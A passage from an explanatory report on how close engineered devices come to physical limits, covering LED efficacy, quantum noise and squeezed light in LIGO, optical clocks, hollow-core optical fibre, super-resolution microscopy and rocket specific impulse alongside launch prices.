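where A, B and C are constants of the material. The An term represents electrons caught by defects, which matters most at low current. The Cn³ term represents Auger recombination, the process that also lowers silicon's limit as a solar cell, and it takes over at high current. Many researchers regard it as the main cause of droop.

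Lamp makers can avoid much of the droop by using more chips with less current through each, but the lamp then costs more. Lamps also lose light elsewhere. The Department of Energy combined the best parts available in 2020:

| | Office ceiling panel | Household bulb | Goal for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package at 25 °C, lumens per watt | 210 | 210 | 250 |
| Share kept when the package heats up | 93% | 86% | 95% |
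| Share kept by the power supply | 88% | 84% | 95% |
| Share kept by the lenses and covers | 92% | 88% | 95% |
| Whole lamp, lumens per watt | 158 | 133 | 214 |

The products on sale were less efficient. The department's examples of high-performing models were a ceiling panel that produced 126 lumens per watt and a bulb that produced 81.

*The next wave of LED lighting* (International Energy Agency, 2026) reports that the best products now reach 230 lumens per watt, already more than the department's goal for 2050. But that goal applies to chips run at a fairly high standard current, and a lamp can exceed it by using many lightly loaded chips.

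### The best lamps and the lamps in use

The IEA puts the average LED sold today at close to 100 lumens per watt, less than half as much as the best. According to the International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's *SSL Industry Report 2025* (2025), only 1.0 per cent of the models listed in the European Union's register of lamps in November 2025 exceeded 210 lumens per watt, and more than half were below 110. In April 2022, 0.07 per cent exceeded 210.

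The alliance estimates that the world's lamps also average around 100 lumens per watt, up from 48 in 2005. People responded by using twice as much light, so electricity use hardly changed. Lighting in buildings and outdoors used about 2,200 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the IEA. If every lamp gave 230 lumens per watt and people used the same amount of light, this would fall to about 960 terawatt-hours. At the maximum of 414 lumens per watt, it would be about 530. Existing products could therefore provide nearly three quarters of the possible saving.

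Price explains part of the gap. The IEA notes that the best products with advanced controls can cost several times as much as basic ones. Some buyers also want something other than efficiency. The alliance cites physician Alexander Wunsch, who argues that the most efficient lamps have the worst spectrum, with too much blue and too little infrared. Adding infrared would lower a lamp's lumens per watt, because the eye can't see infrared.

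The four machines compare as follows:

| Machine | Limit | Best result | Share of the limit not reached | Headroom | Typical machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, tens of megawatts | 100% | 99.13% | 0.87% | 1.009 | 98.2–98.5% |
| Transformer, largest sizes | 100% | Above 99.5% | Below 0.5% | Below 1.005 | About 97–99% for distribution transformers |
| Wind turbine rotor | 59.3% | About 50% | 16% | 1.19 | Lower in a farm, because of slowed air |
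| White LED package | 414 lm/W | 235 lm/W | 43% | 1.76 | About 100 lm/W for whole lamps |

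## Measurement at the limits set by heat and quantum noise

Every measuring instrument has to pick out its signal from noise, the random fluctuations that hide it. Some noise comes from heat, and engineers can reduce it by cooling the instrument. Quantum mechanics adds noise that would remain even at absolute zero.

### Thermal noise

Heat makes the electrons in a resistor move about at random, which produces a small fluctuating voltage even when no current flows. John Johnson measured this noise at Bell Labs in the 1920s, and his colleague Harry Nyquist derived its typical size:

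V = √(4kTRΔf),

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T the temperature in kelvins, R the resistance, and Δf the range of frequencies that the instrument lets through. A one-megohm resistor at 300 kelvins produces about 13 microvolts over a range of 10 kilohertz. In liquid helium at 4 kelvins, it produces 1.5.

No circuit can make a resistor quieter than this at a given temperature, but designers can choose every quantity in the formula. Narrowing the frequency range to a hundredth of its width cuts the noise tenfold but makes the instrument respond more slowly.

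A resistor at temperature T can deliver at most kTΔf of noise power to a receiver over a bandwidth Δf, whatever its resistance. This noise is part of N in Shannon's formula for the capacity of a radio channel. Ground stations for space probes therefore cool their first amplifier, which raises the channel's capacity without changing the code.

### Counting photons

Photons from an ordinary laser arrive at random, which causes a variation in the count called shot noise. A detector that receives 10,000 photons on average will typically count about 100 more or fewer, an error of 1 per cent. With a million photons, the typical error is 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. The relative error falls as 1/√N for N photons, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the light.

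An interferometer uses light to compare two distances. It splits a laser beam, sends the halves along different paths and brings them back together. If one path becomes longer, the two waves line up differently and the brightness of the combined beam changes. With N independent photons, the shift between the waves (their phase difference) is uncertain by about 1/√N radians, which is called the standard quantum limit.

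Entangled photons, whose properties are linked, can in principle do better. For them the uncertainty can fall to 1/N, the Heisenberg limit:

| Photons | Standard quantum limit | Heisenberg limit | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 radians | 0.01 radians | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

### What limits LIGO

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has detectors at Hanford and Livingston in the United States. Each has two arms four kilometres long. A passing gravitational wave makes one arm slightly longer than the other. A wave with a strain (fractional change in length) of 10⁻²¹ produces a difference of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 1/400 the width of a proton.

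*Macroscopic quantum mechanics in gravitational-wave observatories and beyond* (2022) lists the main sources of noise other than quantum noise. *A Quantum-Enhanced Prototype Gravitational-Wave Detector* (2008) puts the division between the two kinds of quantum noise at about 100 hertz. Roughly, the main sources are:

| Frequency | Main sources of noise |
|---|---|
| Below about 20 Hz | Vibration of the ground, and the systems that hold the mirrors in position |
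| 20 to 100 Hz | Control systems, thermal motion of the mirrors' suspensions, and radiation pressure |
| Around 100 Hz | Thermal motion of the mirrors' surfaces, and shot noise |
| Above a few hundred Hz | Shot noise |

Radiation-pressure noise arises because photons push the mirrors they bounce off. The number of photons fluctuates, so the push does too. A more powerful laser reduces shot noise but shakes the mirrors more. With 350 kilowatts of light circulating in the arms, the two effects are equal at 43 hertz, according to Ganapathy, Jia and colleagues, in *Broadband Quantum Enhancement of the LIGO Detectors with Frequency-Dependent Squeezing*. Changing the power makes the total at that frequency worse:

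| Power in the arms | Shot noise | Radiation-pressure noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 kW | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| 350 kW | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1,400 kW | 0.5 | 2 | 2.06 |

The lowest combined value is also called the standard quantum limit, here for measuring the position of a mirror. For LIGO it is

√(8ħ/m) / (ΩL),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, m the mass of each mirror, L the length of the arms and Ω the frequency multiplied by 2π. With 40-kilogram mirrors, it comes to 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴ at 100 hertz, in the units that physicists use for noise in strain. Laser power doesn't appear in the formula, but mass and length do. Mirrors four times as heavy would halve the limit. The formula also assumes that the light's fluctuations in phase and amplitude are unrelated, and a designer can change that too.

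### Squeezed light

In 1981 the physicist Carlton Caves traced both kinds of quantum noise to the port where light leaves the interferometer. Even in complete darkness, the electromagnetic field fluctuates slightly. These vacuum fluctuations enter through the port and mix with the laser light. Caves proposed sending in a specially prepared vacuum instead, which works as follows:

1. A light wave has an amplitude and a phase. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the product of their uncertainties, but not for either one alone.
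2. LIGO shines green light into a crystal, which turns some of the photons into pairs of infrared ones. The links within each pair make the phase of the infrared field less uncertain and its amplitude more uncertain. Physicists call such a field squeezed.
3. The squeezed field, which contains very little light, enters the port in place of the ordinary vacuum.
4. The phase at the detector now fluctuates less, so there is less shot noise.

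Squeezing is measured in decibels of noise power. A 6 dB reduction cuts the power to a quarter and the size of the fluctuations to half.

The GEO600 detector in Germany has used squeezed light since 2009. In LIGO's third observing run, squeezing reduced shot noise by 2.7 dB at Livingston and 2.0 dB at Hanford, according to *Ground Based Gravitational Wave Astronomy in the Asian Region* (2020). But squeezing also makes the light's amplitude more uncertain, which shakes the mirrors harder and adds noise at low frequencies. When Ganapathy and colleagues tried stronger squeezing of this simple kind, the distance at which LIGO could detect merging neutron stars fell by 10 to 15 per cent.

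LIGO therefore needs a quieter phase at high frequencies and a quieter amplitude at low ones. Before the fourth run, engineers added a filter cavity, a pair of mirrors 300 metres apart, to each detector. The high-frequency part of the squeezed field reflects straight off the cavity, while the low-frequency part circulates between its mirrors and comes back with the squeezing rotated from phase to amplitude. In an ideal detector, this would have the same effect as raising the laser power and the mass of the detector's main mirrors.

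With the filter cavities, Ganapathy and colleagues measured 4.0 dB less noise at Hanford and 5.8 dB less at Livingston, both near 1 kilohertz. The range for detecting neutron-star mergers was 15 to 18 per cent greater than without squeezing. The volume of space observed grows as the cube of the range, so LIGO could detect up to 65 per cent more mergers.

In 2024, Jia, Xu and colleagues reported in *Squeezing the quantum noise of a gravitational-wave detector* that quantum noise in the LIGO Livingston detector was up to 3 dB below the standard quantum limit between 35 and 75 hertz. A 2020 experiment had already gone below the limit between 30 and 50 hertz, but it had no filter cavity, so noise rose at all other frequencies.

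The 2024 result concerns quantum noise alone. Noise from other sources was about twice as large at these frequencies, so Jia and colleagues had to estimate it with the squeezing switched off and subtract it. Eliminating the quantum noise would therefore reduce the total by only about 11 per cent, while eliminating the other noise would reduce it by more than half. At these frequencies, a designer would gain more from quieter suspensions, mirror coatings and control systems.

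The squeezing was also not yet ideal. The filter cavity was designed for a detector in which the two kinds of quantum noise would be equal at 59 hertz, but in the real detector they were equal at 37 hertz.

### LIGO's range since 2024

A detector's range is the average distance at which it can clearly detect the merger of two neutron stars, each 1.4 times as massive as the sun. LIGO's range grew from around 80 megaparsecs (about 260 million light years) in 2015 to about 160 megaparsecs a decade later, according to *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025), so the detectors cover eight times the volume. Squeezing accounts for only part of this increase.

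Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *LIGO Detector Characterization*, give the median range for each part of the fourth run, which ended in November 2025:

| Period | Hanford | Livingston |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to January 2024 | 139.4 Mpc | 149.4 Mpc |
| April 2024 to January 2025 | 149.5 Mpc | 159.4 Mpc |
| January to November 2025 | 145.2 Mpc | 146.8 Mpc |

Livingston set the record range of 171.5 Mpc in September 2024. Neither detector regained its earlier sensitivity after a break in spring 2025 for work on the vacuum system. Livingston's median range fell by 8 per cent, about half the gain from squeezing, which means 22 per cent fewer detections in the same observing time.

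Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, had a median range of only 53 Mpc. *Advanced Virgo during the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA fourth observing run* (2026) reports that excess noise prevented much improvement on the previous run. Better squeezing would not have removed that noise.

### How loss limits the gain

Mirrors, lenses and detectors lose some of the light, and ordinary vacuum fluctuations take its place. If a share η of the light survives and squeezing has reduced the noise power to a fraction s, the noise power at the detector is

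ηs + (1 − η).

Suppose an instrument loses 10 per cent of its light. Squeezing by 10 dB (s = 0.1) then reduces the noise power to 0.19 of its unsqueezed level, a reduction of only 7.2 dB. Perfect squeezing (s = 0) would reduce it to 0.1, making the measurement √10, or 3.2, times as precise as without squeezing.

Other quantum states can't do better. In Demkowicz-Dobrzański, Kołodyński and Guță (2012), in *The elusive Heisenberg limit in quantum enhanced metrology*, the bound covers every way of entangling the photons. Compared with ordinary light that suffers the same loss, quantum methods can improve precision by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − η), however many photons the instrument uses:

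| Light lost | Greatest gain in precision | In decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 30 |

The states that would reach the Heisenberg limit if no photons were lost are especially fragile. *Effects of photon losses on phase estimation near the Heisenberg limit* (2009) explains that losing a single photon destroys the link that a maximally entangled state relies on. If each of 100 photons has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, all of them survive only once in about 38,000 attempts. The 1/N rule holds only up to about 1/(1 − η) photons, or ten at this loss.

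GEO600 shows how such a bound can mislead someone who forgets its assumptions. Around 2011, its optics lost 38 per cent of the light. By a simplified calculation, squeezing could then reduce the uncertainty to 0.62 of its ordinary value at best, and the detector had already reached 0.67, leaving a headroom of only 1.09. Demkowicz-Dobrzański and colleagues concluded that any significant improvement would require lower losses. *First demonstration of 6 dB quantum noise reduction* (2020) reports that GEO600 later reached 6 dB, a factor of 0.5. By the same bound, this is possible only with a loss of 25 per cent or less.

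The target for the next generation of detectors is up to 10 dB of squeezing, which requires a total loss below 10 per cent. A superhuman designer would also have to meet that condition, because no better form of squeezing can make up for the lost light.

Quantum error correction, a technique from quantum computing, may help with other kinds of noise. *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) notes that it could restore the 1/N rule. However, it works only when the noise affects the particles differently than the signal does, and photon loss in an interferometer doesn't meet that condition.

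### Optical clocks

An optical clock keeps a laser tuned to the frequency at which an atom absorbs light, and counts the waves. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described a single-ion aluminium clock with a systematic uncertainty of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, or one second in 58 billion years. Gravity makes clocks run faster higher up, and raising this one by 5 millimetres would speed it up by about as much as its uncertainty.

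The uncertainty covers systematic errors, such as those from stray electric fields and collisions with leftover gas. No theorem gives a lowest value for these. The clock also has a random error, which does have a quantum limit, because each measurement finds the ion in one of only two states. For N independent atoms that the laser probes for T seconds at a time, the relative error after τ seconds is at best

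1 / (2πν√(NTτ)),

where ν is the frequency of the light. For one aluminium ion, ν is 1.12 × 10¹⁵ hertz. With one-second probes, the limit is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ after one second, and NIST's clock achieved 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Its headroom on this measure is therefore about 2.5. At that rate, it takes nearly five days for the random error to fall to the level of the systematic one.

Using more atoms or probing them for longer lowers the limit. Other clocks hold tens of thousands of strontium atoms in a lattice of laser light, and physicists can squeeze the atoms' states much as they squeeze light. In 2025 a team at JILA, a research institute in Colorado, used about 30,000 atoms in each of two groups and went 2 dB below the standard quantum limit, which cuts the averaging time needed to reach a given precision by 37 per cent. At the Heisenberg limit, 30,000 atoms would be about 170 times as precise as the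 same number of independent atoms, but reaching it would take near-perfect control of every atom.

### Amplifiers

An amplifier that boosts both the amplitude and the phase of a weak signal must add noise equivalent to at least half a photon at its input, as Caves showed in 1982. Otherwise one could amplify a signal, split it, and measure the amplitude of one part and the phase of the other more precisely than the uncertainty principle allows.

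For microwaves at 6 gigahertz, half a photon of noise corresponds to the thermal noise of a resistor at about 0.14 kelvin. Good transistor amplifiers, cooled to a few kelvin, add roughly ten times that much noise or more. Superconducting amplifiers made from Josephson junctions can come close to half a photon, and laboratories use them to read the bits of quantum computers.

An amplifier that boosts only one of the two properties need not add any noise. HAYSTAC, a search for dark matter at Yale University, combined such amplifiers with squeezed microwaves, and in 2021 its researchers reported that this had roughly doubled the speed of the search.

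### Interferometers found by a computer search

People designed LIGO's layout, sometimes using computers to adjust the details. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program that searches for new layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, too many to test one by one.

Their program starts instead from a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, with up to 463 adjustable quantities. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program can turn one layout into another by gradually adjusting these quantities. It simulates the noise of each version, makes changes that reduce it, and removes parts that make no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours and found more than 50 designs that beat the baseline.

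The baseline was LIGO Voyager, a proposed detector with cooled silicon mirrors. *A Cryogenic Silicon Interferometer for Gravitational-wave Detection* (2020) expects quantum noise to limit Voyager at most frequencies. Krenn and colleagues also tuned Voyager's settings separately for each target, so that any remaining gain would have to come from the new layout. The greatest improvements in sensitivity were:

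| Target | Frequencies | Compared with original Voyager | Compared with tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 | 5.3 |

The average gains are smaller. For supernovae, the best design is on average 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, which could raise the number of detections 3.8-fold. For early black holes, much of the improvement came from tuning the human layout.

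Many of the designs feed laser light into the arms from the side instead of splitting one beam at the corner. The supernova design also sends the signal between two 10-gram mirrors, which are so light that radiation pressure moves them and amplifies the signal. Physicists already knew about this effect, but the program found a new way to use it.

These figures leave out thermal noise. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities and light mirrors. They lengthened the cavities to at least five metres and optimised the designs again, but the general-use design still needs better mirror coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies. They leave for further study how controllable such detectors would be and how much noise and light loss the designs could tolerate.

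The designs have been tested only in simulation, and LIGO still used its conventional layout when the fourth run ended. A design can also score well in simulation and still be useless. When the program checked the noise at too few frequencies, it produced designs with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. Krenn and colleagues had to check 100 frequencies across each range to prevent this.

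## Which limits have held and which rested on an assumption

The Carnot limit applies to every heat engine, but the Shockley–Queisser limit applies only to solar cells with a single band gap, and a designer can build a cell with two. Optical fibres and light microscopes each had a limit that stood for decades before it turned out to depend on a condition that someone could drop. The two views of what a superhuman designer could gain differ on how often limits depend on such conditions.

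### Why glass fibres stopped improving

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of infrared light. In the best glass fibres the light fades by 0.14 dB per kilometre, or about 3 per cent. After 100 kilometres only 4 per cent of it remains, so long cables need amplifiers.

The glass is silica (silicon dioxide), which manufacturers can make so pure that impurities absorb almost no light. Most of the remaining loss is Rayleigh scattering. Heat makes the density of molten glass vary slightly from place to place, and these variations freeze in as the glass cools. The variations are much smaller than the wavelength of the light, and each scatters a little of it out of the fibre, much as air molecules scatter sunlight and make the sky blue.

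Scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so doubling the wavelength cuts it to a sixteenth. But silica absorbs light at longer wavelengths, because the bonds between its atoms vibrate at the frequencies of that light. The total loss is lowest near 1,550 nanometres, so most long-distance links use light of about that wavelength.

*Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* (Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues) reports that the record loss fell from 0.154 dB per kilometre in 1985 to 0.1396 in 2024. That is a 9 per cent reduction in 39 years.

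### Sending light through air

*Beyond Silica Assumptions* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) separates the design rules that apply to all optical communication from those that apply only when light travels through glass. The 0.14 dB floor is a limit of glass, so a fibre that guides light through air could avoid it.

The idea of a hollow guide is older than glass fibre. In the mid-twentieth century Bell Labs sent very short radio waves through coated metal pipes with a loss of only 0.5 dB per kilometre. It abandoned the pipes in the 1970s because they were too difficult to install and uneconomic.

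Light is harder to keep in a hollow core. An ordinary fibre traps light because its core has a higher refractive index than the glass around it, but air has a lower index than glass. The first hollow fibres surrounded the core with a lattice of tiny holes that reflected a narrow range of wavelengths. Their loss stayed above 1 dB per kilometre, mainly because the lattice's many glass surfaces scattered the light.

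The newer design surrounds the core with a few thin-walled glass tubes. Light glancing off a wall reflects from both faces. At most wavelengths nearly all of it returns to the core, but at certain wavelengths it passes through the wall. Walls 500 nanometres thick leak light at a wavelength of about 1,040 nanometres, well away from the 1,550 nanometres that the fibre carries. Smaller tubes nested inside the first ones reduce the leakage further. Well over 99 per cent of the light's power travels in air.

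| Year | Fibre | Loss per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Hollow, with a lattice of holes | 1.2 dB |
| 2019 | Hollow, with nested tubes | 0.65 dB |
| 2022 | Hollow, with double-nested tubes | 0.174 dB |
| 2024 | Best solid silica | 0.14 dB |
| 2025 | Hollow, with double-nested tubes | 0.091 dB |

Losses this small are hard to measure. Petrovich and colleagues first made a fibre about 4 kilometres long, and measurements of its loss by different methods ranged from 0.055 to 0.11 dB per kilometre. They then made a 15-kilometre fibre, measured the light coming out, cut the fibre to 20 metres and measured again. Four of these tests averaged 0.091 dB per kilometre, and a separate method based on light scattered back along the fibre gave 0.095. Most of the team work for Microsoft, which uses these fibres and owns patents on them, but they cite another group that had reached 0.10 to 0.13 with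 a variant of the design.

After 100 kilometres, the new fibre delivers 12 per cent of the light, three times as much as the best glass. The signal also travels about 45 per cent faster.

Glass still scatters light as much as it ever did, and the Shannon limit still holds. As Saber and Jiang explain, a hollow core only improves the signal-to-noise ratio that goes into Shannon's formula. It also allows a stronger signal. In glass, using more than one or two milliwatts per channel degrades transmission, because intense light alters the refractive index and the channels disturb one another. This effect is about a thousand times weaker in air.

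Hollow fibres also have a minimum loss, because heat ripples the surfaces of the molten tubes and the ripples freeze in, as density variations do in solid glass. A wider core keeps more of the light away from the walls but makes the fibre more sensitive to bending. Petrovich and colleagues calculate that widening the core from 29 to 50 micrometres could cut the loss about fivefold, to 0.018 dB per kilometre. The fibre would be stiffer, and its minimum bend radius would rise from 4 to 16 centimetres.

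### Hollow-core fibre in 2026

Hollow-core cables already carry live traffic for Microsoft's cloud service, according to a company manager quoted in Data Centre & Network News' *Huber+Suhner expands Microsoft Azure fibre collaboration*. RCR Wireless News' *Hollow core fiber occasions a paradigm shift in testing* (2026) reports that Microsoft has hired Corning and Heraeus to make more of the fibre and plans to add 15,000 kilometres in 24 months. The Chinese manufacturer YOFC claims in a press release, *AI × Fibre Lights the Way to an Intelligent Future*, that it makes fibre with a loss below 0.1 dB per kilometre at commercial scale.

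In November, Mediasat's *China Sets Distance Record for Hollow-Core Fiber Transmission* (2026) described a test over 1,007 kilometres with standard equipment. The signal arrived in 3.43 milliseconds, compared with about 5 in solid glass fiber.

Joints with ordinary fibre are a weak point of hollow fibre. Franco, in *A hollow-core fiber cable just carried 51.3 Tb/s across 200 km*, puts the loss at each joint at 0.5 to 2 dB in the field. A hollow link needs a joint at each end and loses 0.049 dB less per kilometre than the best glass, so it has to be 20 to 80 kilometres long before it loses less light overall. Joints with losses below 0.2 dB exist but are recent.

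In *Key takeaways and trends from the ofc 2026 conference*, CRU's analysts consider hollow-core fibre too niche to challenge ordinary fibre soon, and report that the industry finds it expensive and hard to make at scale. *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* (Kendall, 2026) also cites CRU for the view that wide adoption is years away. Warwick (2026) expects hollow-core fibre to play a dominant role within five years, in *UK university lab hails ‘first major development in optical fibre technology’*, an article about a research group that works on it. Little public information exists on prices, and almost none on how the thin walls age or what happens when moisture gets into a broken cable. Hollow-core fibre has beaten the 0.14 dB limit, but ordinary fibre is still the better choice for most buyers.

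### How microscopes got past 200 nanometres

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe showed that the finest detail a light microscope can separate is about

d = λ / (2 NA),

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, depends on how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The best ordinary lenses have an NA of about 1.4, so green light of 550 nanometres gives a limit of about 200. Fine detail spreads light over wide angles, and beyond a certain fineness the lens can't collect the light that carries the detail. A single glowing molecule therefore appears as a spot about 200 nanometres wide, and two molecules 50 nanometres apart merge into one spot. Most proteins are only a few nanometres across.

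Electron microscopes passed this limit in the 1930s by using a much shorter wavelength, but they normally need a vacuum, which kills cells. Visible-light microscopes didn't pass it until the end of the century.

Abbe's formula describes when two points that shine together blur into one, but it doesn't limit how precisely one can find the centre of a single spot. Each photon from a lone molecule lands at random within the spot, with a standard deviation of about 100 nanometres. The average position of N photons has an error of about 100/√N nanometres, which is 5 nanometres for 400 photons and 1 nanometre for 10,000.

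In 2006 Eric Betzig and his colleagues, and two other groups, used this to make images:

1. They labelled a sample with fluorescent molecules that light can switch on.
2. A weak flash switched on a few of them at random, far enough apart for their spots not to overlap.
3. A camera recorded the spots, and a computer calculated their centres.
4. Those molecules went dark, and another flash switched on others.
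5. After thousands of rounds, the computer plotted all the positions as one picture.

If 50 molecules lie within the width of one spot and one in a thousand is lit at any moment, a lit molecule has only about a 5 per cent chance of having a lit neighbour within that width. The finished images showed details of about 20 nanometres.

Stefan Hell had proposed a different method in 1994. One laser beam makes the molecules in a spot glow, and a second, shaped like a ring, switches off all but those near the centre. The resolution becomes approximately

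d = λ / (2 NA √(1 + I/Iₛ)),

where I is the intensity of the ring and Iₛ is the intensity at which the switching starts to work well. If I is 99 times Iₛ, the detail is ten times finer. Hell and Betzig shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with William Moerner, who had first detected single molecules with light.

Both methods drop the assumption that all the molecules within a spot shine at the same time. The wave physics hasn't changed, since every spot is still about 200 nanometres wide and the hole in Hell's ring can't be sharper than Abbe's formula allows. But a picture can take minutes and shows only labelled molecules, and strong light can damage living cells. The precision also depends on how many photons a molecule gives off before it stops working, following the same 1/√N rule as shot noise in LIGO.

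### Limits that no design has beaten

A long-standing limit isn't necessarily firm. Abbe's diffraction limit stood for more than a century before microscopes got past it. The Carnot limit has stood for two centuries, but the better reason to trust it is that its proof relies only on the conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics, so a designer has no premise to change.

Shannon's theorem covers every possible code for a given channel, and the bound on comparison sorting covers every method that sorts by comparing items, including those nobody has thought of.

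The second law of thermodynamics has also survived a challenge. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two boxes of gas and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One box would grow hot and the other cold without any work, and an engine could run on the difference. Physicists argued for over a century about where the flaw was. The usual answer today, due to Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, is that the being has to remember what it measures. One bit of information about a molecule yields at most kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. By the Landauer limit, erasing that bit to make room for the next takes at least as much work.

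### A test of premises

Anyone can examine a limit by listing its premises, asking which of them a designer may change, and asking what the change would cost. For the limits discussed so far, the answers are roughly these:

| Limit | Premise a designer can change | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in optical fibre, 0.14 dB/km | Light travels through glass | Fibre that is hard to make and join |
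| Microscope detail, 200 nm | Neighbouring molecules shine together | Slow images and special labels |
| Solar cell, 33.7% | One band gap; tandem cells have two | Durability still unproven |
| Electricity from fuel, by Carnot | The fuel becomes heat first; fuel cells avoid this | Expensive cells that wear out |
| Standard quantum limit in LIGO | The light's phase and amplitude vary independently; squeezed light links them | Optics that lose very little light |
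| Comparison sorting | The program only compares items; radix sort reads digits | Items must consist of digits or letters |
| Yao's bound for hash tables | Each item takes the first free slot tried | More slots to check when storing an item |
| White light, 414 lm/W | The light must show colours well | Distorted colours |
| Wind turbine rotor, 59.3% | No funnel guides extra air to the rotor | A heavy funnel, when a larger rotor would also catch more wind |
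| Channel capacity | None about the code | A better code cannot help; the channel must change |
| Motor, 100% | None | No design can exceed it |

The first step is the hardest, because people often don't notice a premise until someone drops it. For example, Abbe's formula contains a wavelength and an aperture, but nothing in it shows that it matters when the molecules emit light.

### The objection about hindsight

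A sceptic could object that these cases were easy to find in hindsight and don't show how often designers get round a limit. A writer could tell the same five stories whether designers had got round 5 limits out of 100 or 50. The reasoning can also be circular if people call a limit a law of nature while it holds and an assumption once designers get round it.

The history of fibre partly supports the sceptic. The 0.14 dB limit also assumed the use of silica, which looked easy to replace. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers calculated that fluoride glasses could be at least ten times clearer. Decades of work failed to produce a long fluoride fibre that lost less light than silica, because the glass tends to form crystals and is hard to purify. The hollow core succeeded, but only 26 years after the first fibre that guided light through air.

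No one seems to have made a fair count of which limits have held, so the share that a better designer could get round is unknown. Such a count would start from every limit that textbooks and review articles stated at some past date, such as 1985. People who didn't know what happened next would write down each limit's premises and say which ones a designer might change. Someone else would then check which limits had fallen, using a rule fixed in advance for what counts. Hollow-core fibre, for example, has lower loss than solid glass fibre but isn't cheaper, so whether it counts would depend on the rule. The count would also have to record how hard people had tried to beat each limit, since a limit can't be said to have held if nobody tried.

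The circularity is easier to avoid, because anyone can list a proof's premises and test whether any can change before knowing whether a design will beat the limit. In 1985 this test would have shown the fibre limit to be avoidable, since Bell Labs had already sent waves down hollow pipes. The result would have been the same for fluoride glass. Even a superhuman designer can't beat a limit whose premises are all fixed. A premise that can change makes a gain possible, but the test doesn't show whether anyone will achieve it.

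## Designs near the limit on one measure and far from it on others

Even an unbreakable limit applies to only one measure, and users usually care about several. An error-correcting code also has to keep the decoder's energy use and delay low, and two programs that do the same number of operations can have very different running times. Engineers working on rockets, solar modules and file compression also got close to a limit on one measure while much larger gains remained on another.

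### Specific impulse

A rocket pushes itself forward by throwing burnt propellant backwards. Its specific impulse, measured in seconds, is the thrust divided by the weight of propellant it burns each second. L3Harris (2023), which makes the RL10 rocket engine, compares specific impulse to a car's gas mileage. Multiplying the specific impulse by 9.81 gives the exhaust speed in metres per second.

The chemical energy in a rocket's propellant limits its exhaust speed. If a kilogram of propellant releases E joules and all of that energy becomes motion, the exhaust leaves at √(2E) metres per second. Hydrogen and oxygen release about 13.4 megajoules per kilogram when they burn to steam, so their exhaust can reach at most about 5,180 metres per second, a specific impulse of 528 seconds. The true maximum is slightly lower, because the propellants start as very cold liquids.

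A real nozzle has a finite length, so the gas is still warm when it leaves. Some of the steam molecules also break apart in the heat of the combustion chamber, and the energy this absorbs is lost unless the pieces recombine inside the nozzle. Sievers, Tomazic and Kinney's *Theoretical Performance of Hydrogen-Oxygen Rocket Thrust Chambers* therefore gives the ideal performance both with full recombination and with none.

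The best version of the RL10 has a specific impulse of 465.5 seconds, according to L3Harris (2024). That is 88 per cent of the 528-second limit, a headroom of 1.13. Other chemicals offer little more. The highest specific impulse measured in a test firing is 542 seconds, from a mixture of lithium, fluorine and hydrogen, according to *Liquid rocket propellant*. The mixture is impractical because lithium has to be kept molten and fluorine attacks most materials.

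### Launch prices

SpaceX's Falcon 9 burns kerosene, and the specific impulse of its upper-stage engine is only about 348 seconds, a quarter less than the RL10's. It nevertheless made launches much cheaper:

| Rocket | Price per kilogram to low orbit |
|---|---|
| NASA's historical average | $18,500 |
| Falcon 9, 2011 | About $5,200 |
| Falcon 9, 2018 | $2,720 |
| Falcon Heavy | $1,400 |
| Falcon 9, 2026 | $3,246 |

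Contrary Research takes the historical average and the Falcon Heavy figure from SpaceX's 2026 stock-market filing. New Space Economy gives the 2026 figure and the 2018 one, which NASA researchers calculated. The 2011 figure is a posted price of $54 million divided by the roughly 10.4 tonnes that the first Falcon 9 could carry. None of these prices is adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's independent series, *Cost of space launches to low Earth orbit* (2025), is adjusted but ends in 2019.

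The figures in the table are for a full rocket. SpaceX's launches in 2025 carried an average of 13 tonnes, mostly its own satellites. At the 2026 list price of $74 million, that load would cost $5,700 per kilogram. A customer who books a whole Falcon 9 for a four-tonne satellite pays $18,500 per kilogram, the same as the historical average.

Much of the fall in price came before SpaceX first reused a booster in 2017. Sacra, an investment research firm, attributes SpaceX's low costs partly to making 70 per cent of the Falcon 9 in its own factory and using ordinary commercial parts, such as a $5,000 radio instead of a $100,000 one. More thrust and larger tanks then doubled the payload, while the specific impulse of the upper-stage engine rose by only about 2 per cent.

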